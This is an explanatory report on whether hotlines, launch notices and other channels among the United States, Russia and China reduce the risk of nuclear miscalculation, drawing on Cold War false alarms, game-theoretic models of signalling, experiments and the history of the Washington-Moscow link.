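# Can communication channels between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear weapons and AI reduce the risk of miscalculation?

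## How three nuclear powers could misread one another

The United States, Russia and China hold the world's three largest nuclear arsenals. Since 1963 they have set up channels, mostly in pairs, to prevent a misunderstanding from leading to war: direct lines between leaders, advance notice of missile launches, rules for warships that meet at sea, treaties with inspections, talks between officials and, most recently, pledges about artificial intelligence. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, quotes the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov telling a former American ambassador in June 1983 that "war may perhaps not occur through evil, but could happen through miscalculation".

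Miscalculation here means a decision to use or escalate force based on a false belief about what the other side is doing, intends or would do in response. A leader who reads a rival correctly and attacks anyway has not miscalculated, and a hotline would not help. Inadvertent escalation is a related problem, in which a state escalates without intending to because it did not foresee how the other side would read its action. Each can lead to the other, since a step that one government thinks harmless may give its rival a false belief.

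One nuclear power could misread another in four ways. Sensors or computers can show an attack that is not happening. A military exercise can look like preparation for a real attack. An accident or an officer's unauthorized act can be mistaken for government policy. A government can also see correctly what its rival is doing but misjudge how far it can push before the rival retaliates.

### The forces and the clock

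*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, is the standard public source for the size of the arsenals. It has since been updated to early 2026. "Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

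| | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 1,800 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | about 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | perhaps 34 | 620 | 620 |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) also put China's total at 620 warheads. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because much the same small group of analysts produces all three counts. For Russia, there is an outside figure to compare. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command gave a figure of about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, thought the number was closer to 4,400. Official data on deployed forces narrowed such gaps until New START, the last treaty limiting US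 and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

How quickly the weapons could be launched matters as much as how many there are. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads stand on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that provide early warning of an attack and carry orders to the forces. By the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified American papers, US radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust later extended this to 25 or 30 minutes, though a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast still left very little warning time.

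Detection, checking and telephone calls all have to fit into that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Jimmy Carter, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In the late 1970s American planners gave more weight to the option of launching while an attack was still on its way, and the analyst Bruce Blair has argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. This matters for strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power sees a gain in striking first, even in a crisis. Rivals know that a government has a reason to launch quickly if it expects to lose its missiles by waiting.

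China has so far been a partial exception. It stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so its leaders have neither the means nor much need to decide in minutes. But Kristensen and Korda report that China is developing an early-warning system and, by the Pentagon's count, has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. They read this as an effort to make sure that China can strike back. If so, China would also face a problem that the United States and Russia have had for decades, which is how to respond to a warning that may be false.

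### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed large numbers of Soviet missiles. A National Security Archive posting puts the number at 1,400. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had got into the live warning display, and nobody could afterwards reproduce the failure. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

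Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed a failed computer chip worth 46 cents and badly designed messages. NORAD's computers routinely reported that "000" missiles were in flight, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. On 3 June, first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be coming, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Crews started their engines again after another false alert three days later, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that afternoon.

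During one of these alarms Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning with news of some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, a third call came: other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980. (A figure with so many twos in it does look more like the June fault.)

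In each case people compared the computers' report with what the radars and satellites showed, and took the response no further. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts and to trust these "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan worried that officers might have been more nervous, and done something worse, if a Soviet missile test had happened in the same minutes or if relations had been in open crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. A memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection describes how, on a 14 March during Carter's presidency, sensors detected two real Soviet missiles launched from the Kurile Islands. The possible tracks for one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The airborne command post had begun to roll before analysts established, five minutes into an emergency conference, that both missiles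 were coming down in Kamchatka.

A false alarm creates a second danger that the human safeguards do not address. The other side may see the fighters and command aircraft that take off in response to it. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own and so start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

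On 26 September 1983, a year-old Soviet satellite system indicated a mass launch of American missiles, leaving at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged the alarm false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack, since frightened men would have challenged Petrov. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, suggests that if this account is right, the incident reveals more about stability in a crisis than the much more famous exercise that followed it. On this account, the alarm stayed harmless because Soviet commanders believed the United States did not intend to attack. Such beliefs can change, and tensions could be worse than they were in 1983.

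### An exercise that may or may not have frightened Moscow

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters practise decisions and messages without moving armies. In the scenario, Soviet forces overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then entered West Germany with chemical weapons, after which NATO used nuclear weapons. Soviet officers had reason to distrust exercises, because they had used one as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The 1983 exercise also differed slightly from earlier ones. According to a British intelligence summary quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), it used new message formats and simulated a rise from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at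 general alert.

The claim that the exercise nearly caused a war goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram from Moscow suggesting that the exercise might hide preparations for a first strike. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who had headed intelligence for US air forces in Europe, later supported the claim. He wrote in 1989 that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had advised against raising American readiness to match. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive later got the board's report declassified.

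Miles searched East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and found no evidence of a war scare. RYaN, the Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still a research effort in 1983, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance. Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business, although it had held an emergency session over a shot-down airliner two months earlier. Perhaps the most telling detail is that the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the scripted conflict turned nuclear.

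The dispute over the exercise continues. The State Department has removed 15 pages about it, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history. The National Security Archive republished those pages in November 2025, along with a Soviet General Staff analysis from early 1984 that includes a complaint that NATO's exercises of the previous year were hard to tell from preparation for large-scale aggression. In its account of the Soviet side, the Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" launch, but it points out that nuclear forces were on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was following the exercise closely.

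The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Miles has much the stronger case that the Politburo was not frightened, even allowing for records that remain closed. The case is weaker for the airfields. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness and explains it as routine counter-signalling, but a local commander could load aircraft even if the Politburo was calm. Perroots asked what would have happened if the Americans had answered that alert with their own, which the archives cannot settle. Two senior CIA officials, in an otherwise lukewarm reply, granted that another officer in the same post might have recommended a matching alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

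### Accidents and wrong guesses

Soviet memoirs of the period hardly mention Able Archer. They treat the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983 as the most dangerous moment since the Cuban missile crisis. The airliner, flying from New York to Seoul, passed through prohibited Soviet airspace, and a Soviet interceptor shot it down with 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told Erich Mielke, chief of the East German Stasi, that the authorities had been "absolutely convinced" that it was on a reconnaissance mission. Miles adds that the Politburo decided that November not to shoot down the next aircraft that strayed. This is the clearest case from these years of a mistake being taken for policy. A missile fired by a rogue commander would be even harder to distinguish from policy, since from the outside it looks exactly like one fired on orders.

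A government can misjudge the other side's limits without any malfunction. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, in SIPRI's judgement, probably had nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, so if India had assumed Pakistan would show restraint, it was right. Great powers make plans based on similar assumptions. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a search for limited nuclear options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", as quoted by Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Such an option could limit a war or widen it, depending on how the opponent interprets it, and the opponents are hard to assess. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists as unknown how many silos China will finish, how many it will fill, and how many warheads each missile will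 carry.

### What kinds of channel exist

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, such as a ceiling on warheads, often with means of checking compliance. Risk reduction means measures, such as a hotline, that make accidental or mistaken nuclear war less likely without limiting the number of weapons. The two overlap because treaty inspections also provide transparency, meaning information about forces and plans that a rival can see and, ideally, check. Governments that cannot agree on numbers may still agree on confidence-building measures, which are modest, usually voluntary steps that make a state's actions easier to read. Many agreements include notifications, which are formatted messages telling the other side of a launch, an exercise, an accident or a change in forces. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War treaty model can work among three nuclear peers and sees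 more promise in risk reduction.

Governments use the phrase "nuclear safety" loosely. Here it refers to both accidents with weapons and accidents at reactors. Either kind can have effects across a border or be mistaken for something else, and different agreements cover each.

The table shows the state of communication channels between each pair of countries as of December 2026. The entries on Washington's official talks with Beijing and Moscow are based on the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), which also reports the three-way dialogue that the presidents announced in Shenzhen on 19 November. "In place" means that a line or an agreement exists, whether or not calls are answered. Of the three pairs, Russia and China publish the least about their lines and agreements. An AI incident is harmful or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that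 another state could mistake for a deliberate act.

| Kind of channel | US-Russia | US-China | Russia-China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between leaders | In place (1963) | In place (1998) | In place (1998) |
| Rules for military encounters | In place (1972) | In place, voluntary (2014) | In place (1994) |
| Notice of missile launches | In place (1988) | No standing agreement | In place (2009) |
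| Notice of nuclear accidents | In place: weapons (1971), reactors (1986) | In place: reactors only (1986) | In place: reactors (1986) |
| Nuclear data exchange and inspections | Lapsed, February 2026 | Never existed | Never existed |
| Official nuclear talks | Suspended since 2022 | Stalled since November 2023 | Working, periodic |
| Channel for AI incidents | None known | Announced in 2026 | None known |

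## When a message changes what the other side believes

Most rows of the table above describe ways for governments to send each other messages. These messages help only if the receiver believes them, and a sensible receiver asks what the sender would say if it meant harm. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when talk between rivals can convey information. Their findings are discouraging for phone calls during a crisis but considerably more encouraging for routine notices that officials send in advance.

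### Why rivals do not simply tell each other the truth

War costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fail to reach it. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each values the war at $30 (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), and any split that gives each side more than $30 is better than fighting. If each is certain it will win, each values the war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

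Rational governments reach such different estimates only if each has private information, meaning things the other does not know, such as its war plans or how much loss it would accept. Many accounts of miscalculation offer only this explanation. Fearon thought it was incomplete, because two governments that lack information can ask each other for it. It does not explain, for example, why German leaders in 1914 did not ask London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

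His answer is that both sides also have reasons to lie. A government that would back down wants to look ready to fight, because it may then get better terms. One that is ready to fight may hide this to keep the advantage of surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

A simple model shows how the incentive to bluff can make a message useless. State A chooses how much disputed territory to seize, and state B then accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how bad war would be for B. Seizing more gains A more if B accepts the loss, but makes B more likely to fight, and under broad conditions A's best choice carries some risk of war. That risk stays the same if B can announce beforehand which interests it would fight for. If some statement led A to seize less, B would make that statement whether or not it meant it. A can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

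Something like this happened in July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on the 21st that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true and it reached Berlin, but it had little effect on what the German government believed. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

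Japan had a different difficulty in 1904. Its chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at about even, while Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japanese intelligence had a much clearer picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia would have discounted a boast, though, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. (Arms inspectors run into the same conflict between showing strength and keeping secrets.)

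Fearon also describes a cause of war that can operate even when neither side lacks information. He compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other perfectly, but neither can make a promise that the other can rely on. In the model, peace breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined damage both sides would suffer from war, measured as a share of what is at stake. Nuclear war is so destructive that this condition should almost never hold in calm times. It becomes easier to meet once a government has concluded that war is coming anyway, because the government then expects to suffer most of the damage whatever it does and weighs only the advantage of striking first. Leaders can still use a channel to dispute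 that conclusion, but they would have to do it early.

### How much words can carry

Fearon's announcement that changes nothing is an extreme case of an older result from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The paper studies cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, between a sender who knows something and a receiver who needs that information to decide how to act. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges become fewer and wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

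In the textbook version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it might stand for how willing a state is to fight over an island. The sender always wants the receiver to act as if the number were higher than it is. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.1, only two messages are credible, in effect "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A finer scale would fail because senders near the top of one range would claim to belong to the next. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even the two-part scale fails, and the receiver learns nothing from the message.

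MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that a sender and receiver can tell each other everything if they have the same interests, but nothing useful if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Nuclear rivals fall between these extremes because they compete over Taiwan and Ukraine, but none of them wants a war started by a faulty computer chip. Washington might therefore reasonably believe Moscow about a stray missile but not about Ukraine, even when both messages come over the same line.

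*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is doubt about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is a faulty view of what it has done. Misunderstanding concerns beliefs about the other side's beliefs, as when one government wrongly thinks that the other feels threatened by it. A launch notice mainly addresses misperception, and the receiver can often check the sender's claim. A leader who telephones to say "we do not want war" is trying to reduce mistrust, where the receiver has the least evidence to check the claim against.

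If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make its messages accurate, and if the messages are not accurate, the receiver is right to ignore them. Economists call this outcome babbling. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of research on diplomatic communication, notes that it is possible in every cheap-talk model. Two governments that have stopped listening to each other may therefore have decent reasons to keep ignoring each other, even on subjects where both would gain from the truth. That seems a fair worry about current relations between the United States and Russia.

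The classic way to make a message credible is to send a costly signal. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing an alliance, supporting troops abroad, and making a public commitment that a government's own citizens would punish it for abandoning. A signal is informative only if a bluffing state would hesitate to send it, and this matters more than how costly the signal is. In a crisis, mobilisation is convincing partly because it makes war more likely, so a state may have to risk war to show that it would fight. Fearon concludes that costly signals will not remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

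A government trying to show that it is not attacking has an easier task, at least in theory. It needs a signal that would put an attacker at a serious disadvantage but would do almost no harm to a government that isn't attacking.

### A false alarm in numbers

In an illustrative case, a warning centre puts the chance that a rival is attacking at 1%. Its alarm sounds in 95% of attacks and in 5% of other cases. Over 10,000 such occasions, the alarm would sound in 95 of the 100 attacks and in 495 of the 9,900 cases without one. Of the 590 alarms, 95 would be real, or 16.1%. Even when this seemingly accurate alarm sounds, the odds are still about five to one against an attack.

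Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. To update the odds of an attack, multiply them by how many times as likely the new evidence is in an attack as it is otherwise. The odds start at 1 to 99. The alarm is 19 times as likely in an attack (95% against 5%), so the odds become 19 to 99.

The centre now calls the rival, which denies that it is attacking. Suppose 98% of innocent states would send a denial, and 90% of attackers would too. The denial multiplies the odds of an attack by 90/98, which is close to one, so the estimate falls only to 15.0%. Suppose instead that the rival had given advance notice of a missile test at this hour from this site, and that 90% of innocent launches and 5% of attacks have a matching notice. The multiplier is then 5/90, or one eighteenth, which almost cancels the alarm's effect on the odds and lowers the estimate to about 1.1%.

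| What the centre has besides the alarm | Share of attacks | Share of innocent cases | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | – | 16.1% |
| A denial | 90% | 98% | 15.0% |
| A matching advance notification | 5% | 90% | 1.1% |
| A call that brings no denial | 10% | 2% | 49.0% |
| No notification, where one is usual | 95% | 10% | 64.6% |

The last two rows follow from the same assumptions, but in these cases the absence of a message raises alarm. Where states normally announce their launches, an unannounced one looks much worse than it would if nobody announced anything, so a notification agreement could add to the alarm if one party keeps it carelessly. A failure to deny is also far more informative than a denial, provided that the silence is a choice. If a government habitually leaves the telephone unanswered in a crisis, innocent or not, the caller learns very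 little from its silence.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumed 5% chance that an attacker would send a matching notice. An attacker loses nothing by issuing a denial, but an advance notice would put it at a serious disadvantage by telling the victim which launch site to watch and when. If attackers sent matching notices half the time, the estimate would be 9.6% instead of 1.1%, and if they sent them as often as innocent states did, the notice would be worthless as evidence. The calculation also treats the alarm and the message as independent, although a careful attacker would try to make them match.

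The receiver can also compare a notice with its own sensor data. During the Kurile Islands alarm under Carter, a notice naming Kamchatka would have let the analysts test the tracks against it from the start.

### What ordinary diplomacy can add

Governments can learn from diplomatic conversation as well as from costly signals. Trager went through documents written by British foreign policy officials between the Crimean War and the First World War and found that about half of the inferences in them came from diplomatic encounters. The officials had good reason to be suspicious but still learned from these conversations, and his review covers several explanations of how they could.

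The best-known explanation rests on reputation. In Anne Sartori's model, published in 2002 and 2005, states meet in repeated disputes, and rivals temporarily stop believing a state they catch bluffing. A state therefore bluffs less over minor issues so that others will believe it on important ones, though it still bluffs when an issue is worth the risk of exposure but not worth a war. But a state will also fight over more issues to protect its reputation, and for a wide range of values in the model, this effect is strong enough that informative diplomacy makes war more likely.

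Kristopher Ramsay (2011) took a different approach, using a model of international affairs that the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons had originally built for buyers and sellers. In that model, a party can credibly say that it wants to negotiate seriously because saying so improves its chance of a deal but worsens the terms it will get. A party that was not keen on a deal would have less reason to say so.

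Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can damage the whole relationship, because the target may respond by looking for new allies, arming itself or striking first. A government that makes a threat anyway shows that it cares about the issue. Private threats are informative only when the temptations to overstate and to understate resolve are roughly in balance. If the target is too likely to start preparing for war, a determined state does better to say nothing and attack without warning. If the target is too likely to give in, every state will make threats, including those that are bluffing.

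Secrecy can help as well. Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) showed that a state may do better to threaten in private, because a leader who gives way to a public threat loses face. Diplomats are also more likely to admit in private than at a press conference that they would yield on one subject, and this admission can make their firmness on another more believable.

Most of this work is about making threats believable, but people who set up hotlines and launch notices usually want to reassure the other side. The standard model of reassurance is Andrew Kydd's, which has two kinds of state. If its rival cooperates, a benign state would rather cooperate too, while a hostile state would rather exploit the rival. A state can't tell which kind its rival is, and Kydd defines trust as the probability it assigns to the rival being benign.

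Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, express the model's payoffs in dollars. A benign player earns $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents if it alone defects, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing if the other player exploits it. It therefore gains from cooperating only when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, and two benign players who trust each other less than that can end up as enemies.

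Kydd's solution is to play the game twice, with smaller stakes in the first round. If the first stakes are too small, hostile players also cooperate, to win trust they can exploit when more is at stake. If they are too large, benign players won't take the risk. Between these extremes is a range where benign players cooperate and hostile ones cheat, so cooperation shows that a player is benign. Kydd argued that this range exists however deep the mistrust is, and that very suspicious states need only begin with a smaller step. Offensive realists reject this, holding that a state can never be sure enough of a rival's intentions and has to plan for the worst. If Kydd is right, a modest agreement on launch notices could be worth signing between bitter rivals, but only if a hostile government would find it inconvenient to keep.

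### Deception and delay

A government planning an attack gains by appearing peaceful for as long as it can. The French diplomat François de Callières wrote in 1716, in a passage that Trager quotes, that a ruler should make threats only shortly before striking, so that the victim would "not have the time and pretext to guard himself". A government following this advice would keep every channel open and its messages friendly until shortly before it attacked.

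In July 1914, according to Fearon, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate between Austria and Serbia, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He also avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war, since the question would have exposed the pretence. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have grasped until 29 July that Germany needed a sharper warning. By then Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down. The talks about mediation took up days in which a blunter message might have helped to prevent the war.

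Formal notices can be abused in the same way. An attacker could announce an exercise to cover an invasion, much as Moscow used one in 1968. Reputation keeps diplomats fairly honest in Sartori's model, but it is a weak safeguard here because a government that expects to win everything this time has little reason to care whether it is believed next time. Fearon makes the same point about the gunslingers. Repeated dealings do not help them, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because being cheated once may mean death.

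None of this is a good reason to close a channel. A receiver who knows that attackers also send denials will hardly change its beliefs when one arrives, as in the example above, so it loses little by listening. The danger is that leaders will stand down forces or wait for a promised explanation while their warning time runs out, which is what a deceiver wants. The deceiver gains much less if they keep watching their own sensors. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the Stanley Center (2020) quotes in its work on hotlines, thought adversaries should be able to talk even after fighting had begun. Tacit understandings might limit a war, but he saw no assurance that they would, so "keeping communication channels open seems to be one obvious point".

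### What the tests have found

Laboratory experiments come closest to testing the theory directly. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University, which produced 8,046 observations. They varied the first-round stakes from one fifth to twice those of the second round, and the chance that the other player was benign from one third to two thirds. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often after moderate first-round stakes, as Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperation at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign.

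This produced disappointingly little reassurance. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80% of pairs of benign players still ended in conflict even at moderate stakes, although in Kydd's theory initial mistrust is no obstacle. That is discouraging for channels set up when relations are already poor. But the players could not talk, so the experiment tested costly actions and has no direct bearing on a hotline.

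Other experiments let participants communicate, mostly by making threats. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, paid participants to play a game in which a defender tries to keep out a challenger. Threats that cost nothing to make deterred challengers in the early rounds, although on a strict reading of theory they should have had no effect. Defenders who had made these threats then became more willing to fight. *Credible Threats* (2025) similarly found that communicated threats changed expectations and deterred exploitation, but also led to more frequent punishment that was costly to the punisher. Making a threat therefore seems to bind the speaker, which is useful for deterrence but unwelcome in a crisis that both sides are trying to leave.

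Survey experiments have tested one source of costly signals, the penalty that citizens impose on a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Trager cites a 2007 study by Michael Tomz, which found that the penalty exists and is larger when the leader has already used force. He also cites his own experiment with Lynn Vavreck, in which the penalty was larger when the threat was more precise. Other scholars doubt that the penalty matters much in real crises. The experiments also measure only how the leader's own public might react, so they don't test whether a foreign government would believe the threat.

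The evidence from real crises is statistical. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) used trained coders and a language model to break written histories of 475 international crises over the past century into 15,487 events. They then estimated how many steps remained in a crisis after each kind of act. Crises tended to end sooner after mediation and unconditional offers, and also after expressions of disapproval or outright rejection. They tended to last longer after ultimatums, broken-off negotiations, mobilisations and weapons tests.

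The study's design cannot show that talking works. Douglass and colleagues themselves note that mediation may come late, when a crisis is already winding down, or that the historians may have left it for their closing sentences. How soon a crisis ends is also a poor measure for nuclear crises, because a short crisis is not always a safe one. Heavy fighting, too, was a sign that the end was near, presumably because it showed both sides who was winning.

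Data exist for testing confidence-building measures. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, covers 303 treaties and international organisations involving 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006. It ranks each on a five-point scale, from a single exchange of information to shared control of defence policy. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is in the middle. The scale measures expected effectiveness and assumes that more demanding commitments work better, so the ranking is not evidence that they do. The dataset also omits most of the dates on which states abandoned an agreement, so it is poorly suited to studying what happens when one lapses. Published studies that compare the ranking with later crises or wars are hard to find.

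There is even less evidence on hotlines. *Call me, maybe?*, an investigation for Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, found "little empirical evidence" of their effect. No official list of the times leaders have used the Washington-Moscow line has been made public. All the hotline messages from the 1967 Arab-Israeli war are declassified, and the investigation classed 85.7% of them as crisis management and 4.8% as threats, but these categories reflect the senders' aims and don't show whether the messages worked. Comparing states with and without hotlines would not show whether hotlines work either, because better relations could produce both the hotline and the peaceful outcome.

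Wargames could avoid this problem by assigning the channel at random, but *Call me, maybe?* reports that its author knew of none that did so. Two large games published since 2023 varied other things. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) put 580 people through a simulated crisis to study the effects of new technology, chiefly cyber weapons. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes randomised games in which people with at least ten years in national security had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. The level of AI made no observable difference to their strategy. Researchers have also run crisis simulations with AI models as the players, but a model's reaction to a message is weak evidence of how a president would react. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which experienced officials play the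 same crisis with a working line, with a line that the other side does not answer, and with no line.

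## Hotlines between leaders and defence chiefs

No experiments have tested hotlines, so the case for them depends on what happened when governments used them and how often the other side did not answer. Washington and Moscow set up the oldest hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when letters between the two leaders took half a day to arrive.

On 26 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and American warships blockading the island, Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encrypt it and cable it in sections, and Kennedy did not have the whole text for about twelve hours. The next morning, before the White House had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with harsher terms. Kennedy's advisers could only guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or colleagues had overruled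 him. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a Western Union messenger on a bicycle collected his urgent reports from the embassy. Because the embassies would have taken too long, Khrushchev announced by radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

### How the Washington-Moscow link works

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It connected teleprinters, which print at one end what an operator types at the other, rather than the red telephones shown in films. The cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

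The link carries messages between the two heads of government, and each government has promised to deliver incoming ones to its own leader promptly. Military operators type the messages, and those on the American side work in the Pentagon's command centre, with translators on every shift, and forward incoming text to the White House. Each side writes in its own language, so the receiving government does the translation and can check it against the original wording. In 1963 the governments exchanged teleprinters so that the Pentagon could print Cyrillic and Moscow could print Latin letters. Operators test the line every hour, the Americans at even hours and the Russians at odd ones. The test messages are harmless prose, and the Americans have used passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain.

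The planners chose text because a live interpreter can make mistakes, and a leader on the telephone may answer in anger or forget what was agreed. A written message gives the receiver time "to carefully read and then respond" (quoted in Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026) and leaves both sides with the same record.

A bulldozer near Copenhagen and a farmer's plough in Finland had each cut the hotline's cable, so in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add two satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and drawings. Since 2008 the operators have used a dedicated computer link with email.

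Faster equipment has not removed the slowest steps, which are translating, thinking and drafting. On the tensest day of the 1967 Middle East war, an American reply took most of an hour. At that pace, two leaders would struggle to finish one exchange in the 25 or 30 minutes a satellite warning allows. The link suits a crisis that lasts hours or days. It played no part in resolving the false alarm of November 1979, which Leonid Brezhnev raised with Jimmy Carter in a letter days later.

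### What the messages of 1967 and 1973 changed

Leaders first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote that Moscow would work for a ceasefire and that he hoped Washington would restrain Israel. Lyndon Johnson replied that he too wanted the fighting to end. Each leader now had the other's assurance that he wanted to stay out of the war, but a government planning to intervene could have given the same assurance.

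The message of 8 June did more. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 men. Before it was clear who was responsible, the US Sixth Fleet sent aircraft towards the ship, which lay off the Egyptian coast. Soviet vessels were shadowing the fleet, and Egypt had been claiming for two days that American planes were fighting on Israel's side. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to the Egyptian president. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* rightly lists this explanation among the uses that proved the line's worth. The Soviet navy could watch the aircraft and check Johnson's claim, which made it much better evidence than a bare denial.

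On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones. A former ambassador to Moscow checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military", which he could not have done with a telephone call. Johnson replied calmly that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but did not mention this on the hotline, because his advisers expected Soviet submarines to report the change of course. Fighting ended that day. The threat probably made Washington push Israel harder, but Israel had by then taken most of the ground it wanted, so the exchange may have mattered less than those involved thought at the time.

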